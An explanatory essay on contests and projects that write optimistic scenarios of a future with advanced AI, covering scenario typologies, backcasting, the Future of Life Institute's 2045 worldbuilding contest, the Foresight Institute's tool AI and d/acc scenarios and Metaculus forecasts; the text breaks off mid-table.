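# Scenario-writing contests and optimistic visions of a future with advanced AI

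## Scenarios, forecasts and visions: the basic ideas

An optimistic AI scenario describes a future in which advanced artificial intelligence exists and things have gone well. Since 2022, institutes, foundations and companies have paid people to write these scenarios, often through prize contests. The results include short stories, year-by-year timelines, policy plans and films set in an invented decade. The word "optimistic" refers only to the future depicted. The author may think that future is improbable, and may have written about it for that reason.

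A description of a future can address how likely that future is, how desirable it is, and how people could reach it from the present. These are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, nearly everyone would want a 2040 in which AI tutors have taught every child on earth to read. But a description of the classrooms would not show that this future is likely, or explain how people could bring it about, including how they would pay for the electricity.

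Futures studies, the academic field that deals with scenarios, forecasts and visions, has long distinguished between probable, possible and preferable futures. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) return to Roy Amara's 1981 version of this distinction and point out that people would prefer only some of the probable futures, and that some futures people prefer are neither probable nor possible.

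A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that someone can later score against events. A vision is a description of a future its author considers desirable. A scenario is a course of events leading to some future state, whether or not its author claims it is likely. People often defend scenarios as "plausible", which means only that they are consistent with what is known about how the world works. A plausible scenario can still be very improbable, just as any particular hand of thirteen cards is.

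### The AI vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Yelizarova gives a stricter definition in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about a contest to describe the year 2045. She defines AGI as AI at least as good as a human in every task. Requiring "every" task instead of "most" could move the arrival date by years, so two writers who both say "AGI by 2040" may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

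Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. People can check and correct the output of today's systems, but alignment becomes harder when they can no longer judge the output. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has published its own AI scenarios, defines "scalable alignment" as a known method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

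Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The same think tank's working definition of the extreme case is a leading developer going from having automated half of its AI research to having superintelligence in less than a month. People have time to notice mistakes and pass laws during a takeoff that lasts ten years, but they have to rely on existing laws and safeguards if it lasts only a few weeks.

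How hard alignment is is a background variable, a fact that shapes the outcome but that nobody inside the scenario can change. Takeoff speed is at least partly a background variable too. This matters for judging hopeful scenarios, because an author can get a good ending just by assuming that alignment is easy.

### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

The standard way of sorting scenarios comes from Lena Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*. They sort by what the user needs to know. Someone who wants to know what will happen needs a predictive scenario. Someone who wants to know what can happen needs an exploratory one (their word is "explorative"), usually as part of a set. And someone who already has a target, and wants to know how to reach it, needs a normative scenario. Each category has two subtypes, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists:

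| Category | Question | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecasts; what-if scenarios |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External; strategic |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | Preserving; transforming |

A preserving scenario reaches the target within the present structure of society, while a transforming scenario reaches it by changing that structure.

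"What 2026 looks like", which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, is a predictive scenario about AI. It sets out his best guess as a single detailed timeline, covering growing computing power, better algorithms and the incentives of the organisations involved. *AI 2027*, which he later wrote with others, is also predictive. Not everybody would call these scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would not have used the word for anything predictive, but they include predictive work because so many practitioners use the word that way.

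The 2045 contest is a normative example because the organisers fixed a good end state and entrants had to explain how the world got there.

"Normative" is a slightly misleading label, though. As Kishita and colleagues observe, a normative scenario in this sense is about fulfilling a goal, and its author needn't have shown that the goal is good. So the typology covers how likely a future is and how it might be reached, but has no category for whether it is desirable. Desirability needs a separate argument, which writers of hopeful scenarios often don't give, perhaps because the future they describe seems obviously good to them.

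### An exploratory set: five scenarios, ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a good example of the exploratory type. It contains five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding) to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Each scenario has two endings. The report sorts the scenarios by whether automated research drives rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

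In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of high-quality training data and investors lose patience. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on one last training run, with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the results are disappointing. AI stocks crash, most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is cheap, widespread and rather ordinary. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival firm releases a comparable model that anyone can download, a research collective breaks its protections in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

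In the happier ending, the big training run fails. An author told to describe a wonderful future full of powerful AI would probably never have written that ending, which is one argument for exploring possible futures before choosing a goal.

In a second scenario, Big AI, a few companies deploy capable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and consolidate their hold on the market. The scenario has two endings, neither of which is a vision in the sense defined above. In one, tireless digital workers drive growth while labour and ethics fall behind. In the other, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

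The team began with 25 factors that might change important decisions, such as whether AI can automate AI research or whether China, the EU and the US sign a binding safety agreement. They cut these to nine that were as causally independent as they could manage, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. They then threw out the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. A group of outside experts commented along the way.

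The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models circulate without large-scale misuse. Its staff wrote that they did not consider such worlds unlikely, but thought misuse more relevant for policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That is a sensible choice if the aim is to prepare governments for trouble, but it means that the mix of good and bad endings doesn't show how likely each is. This is the practical meaning of the Centre's statement that the scenarios are not predictive. A year of rapid progress in 2026 would count against the team if it had offered the Plateau scenario as a forecast, but as an exploration, Plateau fails only if it was a poor preparation for the range of things that might have happened.

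### Backcasting: starting from the end

Normative scenarios have their own method, called backcasting. In the 1970s, after the oil shocks, most energy planners extended existing trends and concluded that their countries would need many more large power stations. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins instead started from a society that used little energy, most of it renewable, and worked back to the policies that would produce it. John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). Its distinguishing feature, in a line of his that Geurs and van Wee quote, is a concern with "how desirable (energy) futures can be attained" rather than with which futures are likely.

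Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, widened the method from energy to human activity in general and proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. It has six steps. Take as an example a 2045 in which AI has cut deaths from infectious disease. (The figures and dates here are made up.)

1. Determine the objectives. A health ministry wants to know which of its decisions in the next five years will matter most for deaths in 2045.
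2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. Yearly deaths fall to a fifth of the present number by 2045. One constraint is that the AI tools which help to design vaccines must stay out of reach of people who want to build pathogens.
3. Describe the present system: who dies of what and where, how long a vaccine spends in trials, how many clinics have a working refrigerator.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning whatever the ministry can't control. Population growth is one, and the pace of AI progress is another.
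5. Construct the scenario.
6. Analyse its impacts, including costs and side effects. If the scenario breaks a constraint, go back and change it.

The fifth step is to work backwards. For deaths to be that low in 2045, new vaccines and drugs must reach remote districts by about 2041. Factories must therefore be making them cheaply by 2038, and regulators must have approved them by 2036. Large trials must then start around 2031, in the countries where people die of these diseases. For that, AI systems must produce good candidates by 2030, and someone must start collecting the data for those systems more or less now.

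AI's most visible contributions come in the first few years, and the remaining steps are trials, factories and clinics. A ministry that had pictured only the end state might have spent its whole budget on computers, leaving nothing for the later steps.

A backcast doesn't show how likely its future is. Five links connect today's data collection to the remote districts. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Other routes might lead to the same goal, so 33 percent isn't the overall chance of success. But a chain can be more likely than not to break somewhere even if every link looks solid. Robinson meant backcasts as a way to compare the feasibility and consequences of different futures, not as blueprints.

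In the early 1990s researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden, and later in Canada, began to include citizens and companies in the exercise. According to Kishita and colleagues, organisers hoped that people who had helped to shape a plan would be committed to it, and that the plan would have more legitimacy. The method is now routine enough that New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet offers a workshop version, in which participants list the changes that a desired future requires, test them, choose a pathway and write an action plan. Organisers of public contests for hopeful AI futures also want to hear from many people, but the participants usually have no ministry to carry out their plans.

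### From nuclear strategy to invented worlds

Scenario writing is older than backcasting. It goes back to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the American military in the 1940s and 1950s. Herman Kahn, a strategist there, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. He had no past nuclear wars to base calculations on, so he used invented sequences of events to find out where existing plans made no sense. In 1967 he and Wiener applied the approach to society at large in *The Year 2000*.

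Planners at the oil company Shell took up the idea, and in the early 1970s a group around Pierre Wack wrote scenarios for its managers. In one, oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. The oil embargo of 1973 made the exercise famous. Wack wanted managers to question their assumption that oil would stay cheap. They could have accepted or rejected a single forecast, even a good one, and then forgotten it. RAND and Shell still publish scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations used recent ones from both as models.

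The Shell story is so appealing that it may have given scenarios a better reputation than the evidence supports. The European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates often claim. The limited research on impacts suggested that scenarios can make decisions more robust and help individuals learn. They helped less when they identified threats to which nobody had a workable response.

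Worldbuilding comes from novelists, film studios and game designers, who construct an imagined world, with its history, politics and technology, before or alongside the story set in it. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, explains it with *Star Wars*. The rules of that world make travelling faster than light easy and AI apparently very hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. Within these rules there are particular planets, ships and customs. The audience learns the rules without anyone listing them, and would notice at once if something from *Star Trek* appeared.

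Worldbuilding adds daily life to the scenarios of Kahn and Shell. Strategists' scenarios seldom describe details such as what people eat for breakfast, and without such details it is hard to say whether one would want to live in the world described. But worldbuilders test for internal consistency, which is a weak test of a claim about the real future, since the fictional *Star Wars* galaxy passes it.

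People who work with hopeful AI scenarios disagree about how to use them. Some think the first step is to describe a good future in enough detail that others can want it or object to it. Others would rather compare several hopeful futures and forecast the milestones on the way to each. Some want a plan with decisions and dates. Others care most about spreading hopeful stories, because they think people's expectations affect what they build. And some distrust hopeful scenarios altogether, because they suspect that an author who has to reach a happy ending will find a way to believe in it.

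## Picturing a good 2045: the Future of Life Institute's contest

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, opened its 2045 contest in January 2022. Its staff explained why in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good). They argued that steering technology well requires knowing what we are aiming for, and that to know which future we would like most, we must first picture the ones we could plausibly have.

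Aguirre explained the idea on the Future of Life Institute's podcast by comparing a society with a person. People with goals for their work and family end up with different lives from people who go through random motions each day. He thought societies had lately set themselves fewer goals and let capitalism and technology carry them along. He didn't expect any entrant's world to come about, but he thought a society with a goal would get closer to it than a society without one, because its members would know what to start on now.

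His other premise was that people put nearly all their imaginative effort into disasters. He didn't object to disaster stories, which he compared to the way parents keep a child from being run over by imagining everything that could happen. But he thought a parent who imagined only disasters would not be a great parent, because they would never weigh the risks against the opportunities. Yelizarova added that hopeful futures are harder to imagine than dystopias, because describing one in detail requires answers to some of today's hardest problems.

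The comparison with a person carries most of this argument, and I think it is weaker than it looks at first.

A society usually finds it harder to act on a goal than a person does, because its millions of members want different things. A detailed picture of 2045 might mainly show them how much they disagree. Yelizarova called agreement on a desirable future a huge challenge, and partly for that reason she wanted entrants from many countries and professions.

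The claim about dystopias rests on familiar examples rather than a count. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, lists *Blade Runner*, *Westworld*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. On the forum, the commenter Czynski, who gave no count either, replied that plenty of effort goes into imagining good futures, and that the institute disliked the results, which were either bad utopias or good ones that frightened people.

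### Four goals

The institute's first goal was to get people, including its own staff, to think more positively about the future. The staff hoped to reach a wider public later, perhaps by working with screenwriters or publishing some of the stories.

They also wanted ideas for policy and for projects to run or fund. The institute had already held a worldbuilding meeting with fairly similar ground rules, the 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, which brought together 40 or 50 people. Participants came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must act in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Aguirre said the idea led to two published papers, and he doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise.

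The third goal was to find collaborators outside the institute's usual circle, especially artists and writers, whom it lacked.

The last goal was better messaging. The staff worried that a vivid picture of a catastrophe makes people respond to the possibility of it, however unlikely it is, and turn against the technology altogether. Telling them that the risk can be reduced doesn't help much, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need to know what they might gain, but the staff found this hard to describe for AGI and hoped that the winning entries would supply material.

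How plausible an entry needs to be depends on which of these goals it serves. A talented illustrator is worth meeting even if the 2045 she depicts could never happen, but a policy idea that relies on an impossible scenario may be useless in practice.

### The ground rules

Every entry had to fit seven assumptions:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
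- The US, the EU and China have kept an uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects look good.

Yelizarova said the organisers chose 2045 because most people alive in 2022 could still expect to see it. In a more distant year, entrants could have reinvented almost everything. Aguirre said the organisers wanted AI to be the one great change, so they kept the rest of the world as close to the present as they could.

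### What an entry had to contain

The first of the four parts was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events (such as a treaty or an invention) and one figure (such as the change in GDP or life expectancy) for each year. The judges would mark down entries whose timelines covered fewer than 23 years and disqualify those that covered fewer than ten.

This makes it hard to skip the awkward years. An author who wants a treaty on AI inspections in 2034 has to include the negotiations and whatever frightened governments into them. The figures are a further check. If GDP rises by 25 percent a year for the last five years, the economy triples (1.25⁵ is about 3.05), and the rest of the entry ought to describe a place where that has happened.

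Entrants next had to write two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. Aguirre illustrated the use of these stories with a self-driving car. An author who puts a character in one has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on her. He thought people seldom reach such questions when they discuss a technology in the abstract.

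The third part was a set of 14 questions. Each answer had to be under 250 words, except the one on who makes national decisions in the US, the EU and China, which could be up to 500. One question was "How has your world avoided major AI/AGI arms races and wars?" Another was about how AGI "has remained safe and controlled, at least so far". One at the end was "What's been a notable trend in the way that people are finding fulfilment?"

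Several questions made it difficult to rely on averages. Entrants had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and of the poorest 20 percent, and to say how much the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, had changed since 2022. They also had to name the human rights that people in the US enjoyed more securely than in 2022 and those they enjoyed less securely, then do the same for a second country, which would have been hard for an author who had thought only about the benefits of AI.

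Entrants could choose any distribution of AI capability, and their choices varied. Among the finalists, Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, imagined a single AGI linked to nearly every human brain, while a team of three from Nairobi imagined more than 1,000 separate AGIs.

None of the questions covers background variables, such as how hard alignment turned out to be or how fast the takeoff was, although Robinson's backcasting method has a step for these. An entrant could assume convenient values for them without saying so, which a commenter called kokotajlod described as playing on "easy mode". Entrants also had less than a page to explain how their world had solved the problem of controlling AGI, which researchers had not solved.

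The last part was a piece of art, music, video or other non-text media, no longer than five minutes and made after the contest opened. Some forum readers disliked this requirement. One said they were fairly confident as a writer but had no talent for anything else, and would find making such a piece embarrassing. Others defended it, arguing that written fiction alone doesn't draw most people in. The requirement suited the messaging goal better than the policy goal, and it gave people with different skills a reason to form a team.

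The four parts also had to fit together. For instance, if an answer described a new institution, a character in one of the stories might work there.

### Entries, judging and prizes

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page gives totals of 144 teams, 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 finalists. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research organisation whose team reached the final, put the number of registrations at about 500. Fewer than a third of those who registered therefore finished an entry, perhaps because the institute asked for so much.

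The judges looked for worlds that were plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. Aguirre took "plausible" to mean that a world should make sense, obey the laws of physics and contain technology that people could have by 2045. An aspirational world was one that "we would like to inhabit". Entrants did not have to choose the most probable path and were not asked for a probability anywhere on the form.

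After the deadline of 15 April 2022, the judges had a month to choose 20 finalists. The institute then published the finalists' entries and invited public comments for another month. The judges were to consider these comments when ranking the finalists. In *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner encouraged forum readers to take part and recommended his favourites, disclosing that he was a contestant himself. A public round may favour teams with large followings, although the judges made the final decision.

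The advertised purse is confusing. The launch post promised more than $100,000, the contest page "up to $100,000", and the *IEEE Spectrum* article up to $140,000. The prizes listed at launch come to $70,000 at most. Aguirre's explanation on the podcast accounts for the gap. The organisers wanted people to work in teams, so they increased the prize with the size of the team, and doubled it for a team of five. Each member of such a team would get two fifths of what a lone winner got, instead of one fifth. If the doubling applied to every prize, the sums were as follows:

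| Prize | Number | Each, for a lone entrant | Total, all lone entrants | Total, all teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 | up to $20,000 |
| **Total** | | | **up to $70,000** | **up to $140,000** |

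The amounts the institute actually paid are less clear. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced the winners without giving any sums. First place went to Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand. The launch list had two second prizes, but at least three entries came second: "Peace Through Prophecy" (Future of Life Institute, 2023), "Crossing Points" (Future of Life Institute, 2023), and the world of a seven-person Cambridge team, reported in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Under the launch rules, a team of five in second place would have received $20,000, as much as a lone entrant in first.

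### Do the ground rules contradict one another?

Readers of the launch post soon objected to the rules. The first commenter thought that no story could both follow them and be plausible, and worried that the contest would spread wrong assumptions. The commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, a change so fast and deep that little of the old world would remain recognisable. On this view, the familiar balance among the US, the EU and China would be gone after five years of AGI. Another reader found it strange that entrants had to imagine AGI without any surprising upset in power.

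Czynski went further, arguing that if AI systems could improve themselves at all, even slowly, they would transform nearly every sector at once and disrupt world politics, so the rules described "no takeoff at all". Czynski thought the least realistic picture of the future is one that looks normal, and urged entrants to break the rules.

One organiser, who accepted partial responsibility for the combination of rules, replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". A fast takeoff was not certain, as forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave about a 20 percent chance at the time to a takeoff lasting more than 60 months. The organisers had kept the rest of the world similar in the spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and did not claim that the result was the most likely future.

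A reader distrusted the 20 percent figure because people who expect a singularity have little reason to compete for points that will be worthless after it. The organiser answered that Metaculus was still a good summary of what experienced forecasters thought. But even if the figure was right, it covered only one of the rules. If, for illustration, the three powers stayed in balance in half of the slow takeoffs, and half of those worlds also avoided a major war, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent. A world with a 5 percent chance can still be plausible. So the organiser's reply answers the complaint that the rules describe an improbable world, but not Czynski's complaint that they describe an impossible one.

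A commenter called Rohin suggested a way round the problem. "AGI" is a vague term, so an entrant could apply it to the AI that exists about seven years before the singularity. Five years later, the singularity would still be two years away. A reply to Czynski gave a numerical example, using a common definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9 percent a year, roughly twice the rate at the time. If growth reaches 9 percent halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that time is called AGI, then four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling, so the singularity is at least six years away.

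The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the AGI being fairly weak. An AI that matched humans in every task, as Yelizarova's definition requires, could also do AI research, so Czynski's point about self-improvement would apply from the day it arrived. The calculation also concerns timing, not power, so it doesn't rebut Czynski's reply that growth of this kind would still disrupt world politics.

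"Varying one thing at a time" is good advice when the other things stay the same, as when a gardener tests a fertiliser on one of two beds that get equal water and light. But AGI would change the balance of power. A country whose AI could run factories and design weapons a year before its rivals' AI could would have an advantage that no country had in 2022. To keep the balance, the author must add something else, such as a treaty or shared access to the best systems, and so vary at least two things.

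Aguirre gave a better defence on the podcast. He admitted some tension between the power of AGI and a world not so different from today's, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. The institute had added a similar explanation to its launch post on 21 January 2022, saying the rules were meant to focus entrants on how to avoid power upsets, wars and catastrophes. On this reading, the balance of power is part of the question, and entrants have to work out what could preserve it. Backcasters routinely do this, and they are free to choose an unlikely target.

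But they do need a target that somebody could reach. Forum readers found several ways to satisfy the rules. In kokotajlod's version, AGI already holds the real power, but people have asked it to release new technology slowly, and it delegates many decisions to the US, the EU and China because people still want those governments to matter. A reader who defended the contest suggested an AI that reaches nearly human ability and then stops improving, but thought progress was very unlikely to stop at such a convenient level. In "Hall of Mirrors", one of the winning worlds, life stays fairly calm because people's habits and the stories they tell themselves change so slowly.

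So the rules are not strictly contradictory. But kokotajlod's version keeps the balance of power in name only, and the judges seem to have been relaxed about this too. The Cambridge team won a second prize for a world governed by one central AGI system. The Future of Life Institute says this world eventually moves "beyond" nation states.

The remaining difficulty is using the entries for policy. If a safety plan in an entry works only because the contest rules kept the great powers in balance, a government that copies the plan needs the same balance, and the entry may not explain how to achieve it. A reader looking for ideas would have to check whether each one would still work if the balance failed.

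### After the contest

The organiser described the contest as a first step, and said that others with different and more radical assumptions might follow. Such follow-ups matter for the "one thing at a time" defence, because readers can't tell from a contest with a single set of rules which features of the entries depend on those rules. The institute's contests of 2024 and 2025 did not repeat the 2045 exercise with different ground rules. *Superintelligence Imagined* offered $70,000 for creative works about the risks of superintelligence and drew more than 180 entries. The *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* offered over $100,000 for digital media on the ideas in the essay *Keep The Future Human*.

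The Future of Life Institute later became a partner in a contest for television scripts set in hopeful futures. In September 2023 it launched a podcast series, *Imagine a World*, in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight winning entries. In the trailer, the institute said that it endorsed none of the creators' ideas, and that listeners might love some of the worlds and not want to live in others. It asked them to consider after each episode whether they would want to live in that world and, if not, what they would prefer.

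## Comparing hopeful futures and forecasting their milestones

The 2045 contest gave every entrant the same ground rules. AI Pathways, published in 2025 by the Foresight Institute, instead describes two hopeful scenarios for 2035 that start from different decisions about AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios for the institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The institute also worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones on the way to each scenario.

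The institute thought discussion of AI futures had settled on a few trajectories, often involving AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It chose two alternatives that people often mention but rarely work out in detail. *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

Readers who compare two attractive futures, rather than just accepting or rejecting one, can see what they would give up by choosing either. Suppose both futures include cheap new medicines, but in only one can a single authority switch off every large AI system. The medicines are then no reason to prefer either future, and readers have to decide what they think of the authority. A foundation could also use the comparison to look for projects worth funding in both futures.

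The comparison could have been broader, though. The Future of Life Institute presented both scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI" in its podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), so someone who wants to know whether a good future with AGI would be better than either needs a third scenario.

Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the reports through several rounds of feedback. They list 13 contributors for each scenario, and no name is on both lists, so the comparison between the scenarios depends mostly on Petrini and Erkers.

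### Tool AI

Tool AI is AI built to do bounded tasks under human direction, without general autonomy, such as a program that predicts the shape of a protein. An AI that is told to cure a disease and then hires contractors and orders laboratory supplies by itself is not tool AI.

The scenario starts from the assumption that powerful systems with limited agency could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. Aguirre, one of the contributors, makes the same argument in his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He points out that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech, play games or model scientific problems, are much narrower than chatbots but superhuman at their tasks. They may fail in unusual cases because they are so narrow, but he thinks they can greatly speed up other technologies without AGI. He also thinks there are many possible designs between the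 totally narrow and the fully general.

This future results from a decision to scale up systems that assist people rather than systems that act autonomously. Safety then depends on human oversight, which takes time. If a tool proposes a new chemistry experiment every minute and a chemist needs ten minutes to check each one, she can approve at most one in ten. A rival laboratory that lets its AI run the experiments unchecked could go ten times as fast, but with a greater risk of accidents.

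So each developer has a reason to loosen the limits, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept them. Developers were already selling agents when the scenario came out, so some would have to withdraw products as well as change their plans. The institute seems to have seen this as a weak point. It recorded a podcast in which it asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario, including the incentives, liability, and whether a tool AI future could happen.

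Petrini and Erkers propose capital dividend funds, which are national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this idea very important because people who can no longer earn a wage could still have income and influence through what they own.

Each citizen's income from the fund would depend on its size. For illustration, if the fund held $50,000 in shares for each citizen and paid out 4 percent a year, everyone would get $2,000, which would help but not be enough to live on. Petrini and Erkers accept that poverty would still be a problem in this future. The forum reader was more hopeful and expected the automation of knowledge work to increase demand for physical jobs and lift most people out of poverty, until robots took those jobs too.

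Petrini and Erkers reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. The same forum reader found this surprising. In a survey the reader had run on the forum, a ban on AI agents got one vote out of 39, and it had little support in a similar survey on LessWrong, a related discussion site. The reader acknowledged that the survey option implied a permanent ban. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, which would let society prepare and build AGI later if it wanted to. The interviews and surveys are weak evidence of wider opinion, because the surveys were small and Petrini and Erkers chose their experts for a project about alternatives to AGI.

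The word "interim" matters more than the numbers. If tool AI is a stage, the scenario for 2035 is unfinished, because somebody will have to decide when the stage ends. Waiting to build AGI also only helps if everyone waits. A country that built only tool AI for ten years while another country built AGI would have given up its influence over how AGI arrived.

### d/acc

The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *d/acc* (2025), he explains it as decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general but worries that superintelligent AI, if built in the wrong way, could lead to doom or leave humans permanently without power. He proposes speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm.

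The word "differential" matters here because speeding up every technology by the same amount gives defenders no extra time. Suppose that a cheap method of detecting new viruses in sewage will arrive in 2029, and a cheap method of designing such viruses in 2031. Defenders have two years to get ready. They still have two years if every technology arrives a year earlier, but they have four if only the detection method arrives two years earlier.

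Petrini and Erkers wanted to make this philosophy concrete, since its supporters had mostly left it abstract. They start by assuming that communities can coordinate well enough to drive progress in science, government and infrastructure from the bottom up. Much of the safety in their world comes from resilience, because local systems keep going if a central one fails.

In the scenario, for example, communities own microgrids, small networks of solar panels and batteries. A microgrid normally stays connected to the main grid. Its owners earn money by buying or storing power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, and the grid operator pays them to help keep supply steady. AI software predicts demand and moves power between the central grid, the community's batteries and electric cars. When the main grid fails, the microgrid disconnects at once and supplies its own neighbourhood.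 Petrini and Erkers imagine that the most successful projects sold services to the grid rather than trying to do without it, and that these sales paid for their development.

The forum reader liked this last idea but wrote that batteries able to cover several days were still far too expensive, although compressed air and pumped water are cheaper at large scale. The business model also has a problem. A community that uses 10 megawatt-hours a day can fill a 4 megawatt-hour battery at noon and empty it every evening, so the whole battery earns money daily. Getting through three days without sun or grid power would take 30 megawatt-hours, and the extra 26 would sit idle for most of the year. The income therefore pays for hours of backup but probably not for days.

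Petrini and Erkers acknowledge a related problem, which they call "resilience inequality". Rich communities can afford backup systems that last for days, while poorer regions remain vulnerable whenever the grid fails. This is a major drawback for a scenario whose main promised benefit is resilience.

The reader had smaller doubts about other parts of the scenario. Local container farms would be very inefficient if they relied on artificial light. Very small nuclear reactors might suit isolated places like Alaska, where people have to ship in diesel, but would struggle to compete with bulk power elsewhere. Scientists in the scenario divide their careers between universities, prediction markets, open-source work and business, but most real scientists would rather specialise.

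Decentralisation also helps attackers, a harder problem that none of these objections covers. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' bad endings, the release of a freely downloadable model leads to a wave of automated hacking. A d/acc future needs defences to stay ahead of such attacks year after year. Whether they can is at least partly a background variable, because some attacks may be easier to carry out than to stop.

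### The two futures side by side

| | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Tools can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI | Communities can coordinate well enough to drive progress |
| Main decision | Scale up AI that assists people, and limit its autonomy | Speed up defensive and decentralised technologies |
| Safety | Human oversight of controllable systems | Defensive technology and local backups |
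| Power | Democratic control; public funds that own shares in AI | Many communities and institutions, with no single centre |
| Growth | Faster science, with delays for human checks | Bottom-up innovation; local systems that earn money |
| Admitted cost | Poverty remains a problem | Poorer regions stay vulnerable to grid failures |

The acknowledged drawbacks of both scenarios involve inequality, and choosing a different kind of technology isn't enough to eliminate it in either one. A government that wanted either future would need a policy for people who own very little.

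Erkers also discussed combining the two scenarios on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. This looks easy in some areas. For example, a narrow AI tool could design a vaccine that small local factories then make. Enforcement is harder. If some developers want to build autonomous AI anyway, somebody must be able to inspect their data centres and stop them, but supporters of decentralisation want to avoid giving any body that much power. A combined scenario would have to explain who inspects the data centres and who can overrule the inspectors.

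### Turning milestones into questions

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already combined AI scenarios with forecasts in a 2023 workshop, also called AI Pathways. Professional forecasters and subject experts assigned probabilities to a range of plausible scenarios to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. Foresight's project started with futures chosen as worth exploring, and its forecasting questions concern key milestones in each one.

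A milestone usually needs to be made more specific before anyone can forecast it. "Communities have reliable backup power" is too vague. A usable version might be this invented question: "On 31 December 2030, will at least 5 percent of US households belong to a microgrid that can run for 24 hours without the main grid, according to official figures?" It sets a threshold, a date and a source for the answer. It also specifies how long the backup power must last, which the original left out. If the battery arithmetic above is roughly right, forecasters might give a 24-hour requirement a fair chance of being met and a 72-hour requirement almost none.

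The $5,000 prize for the Metaculus questions went to the eight contributors who wrote the best comments, regardless of how accurate their predictions were. This suited questions that would take years to resolve, because the judges could assess comments immediately. It also gave sceptics a reason to take part, since someone who thought every milestone unlikely could win by explaining why. A member of the project team invited the forum reader to post the points about capital dividend funds on Metaculus too, because the prize was meant to encourage such comments.

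Metaculus has a general list of AI questions, covering much more than this project, and four of them bear on the two scenarios. These were the community forecasts on 20 June 2026:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will the first general AI system be devised, tested and publicly announced? | February 2033 | about 1,900 |
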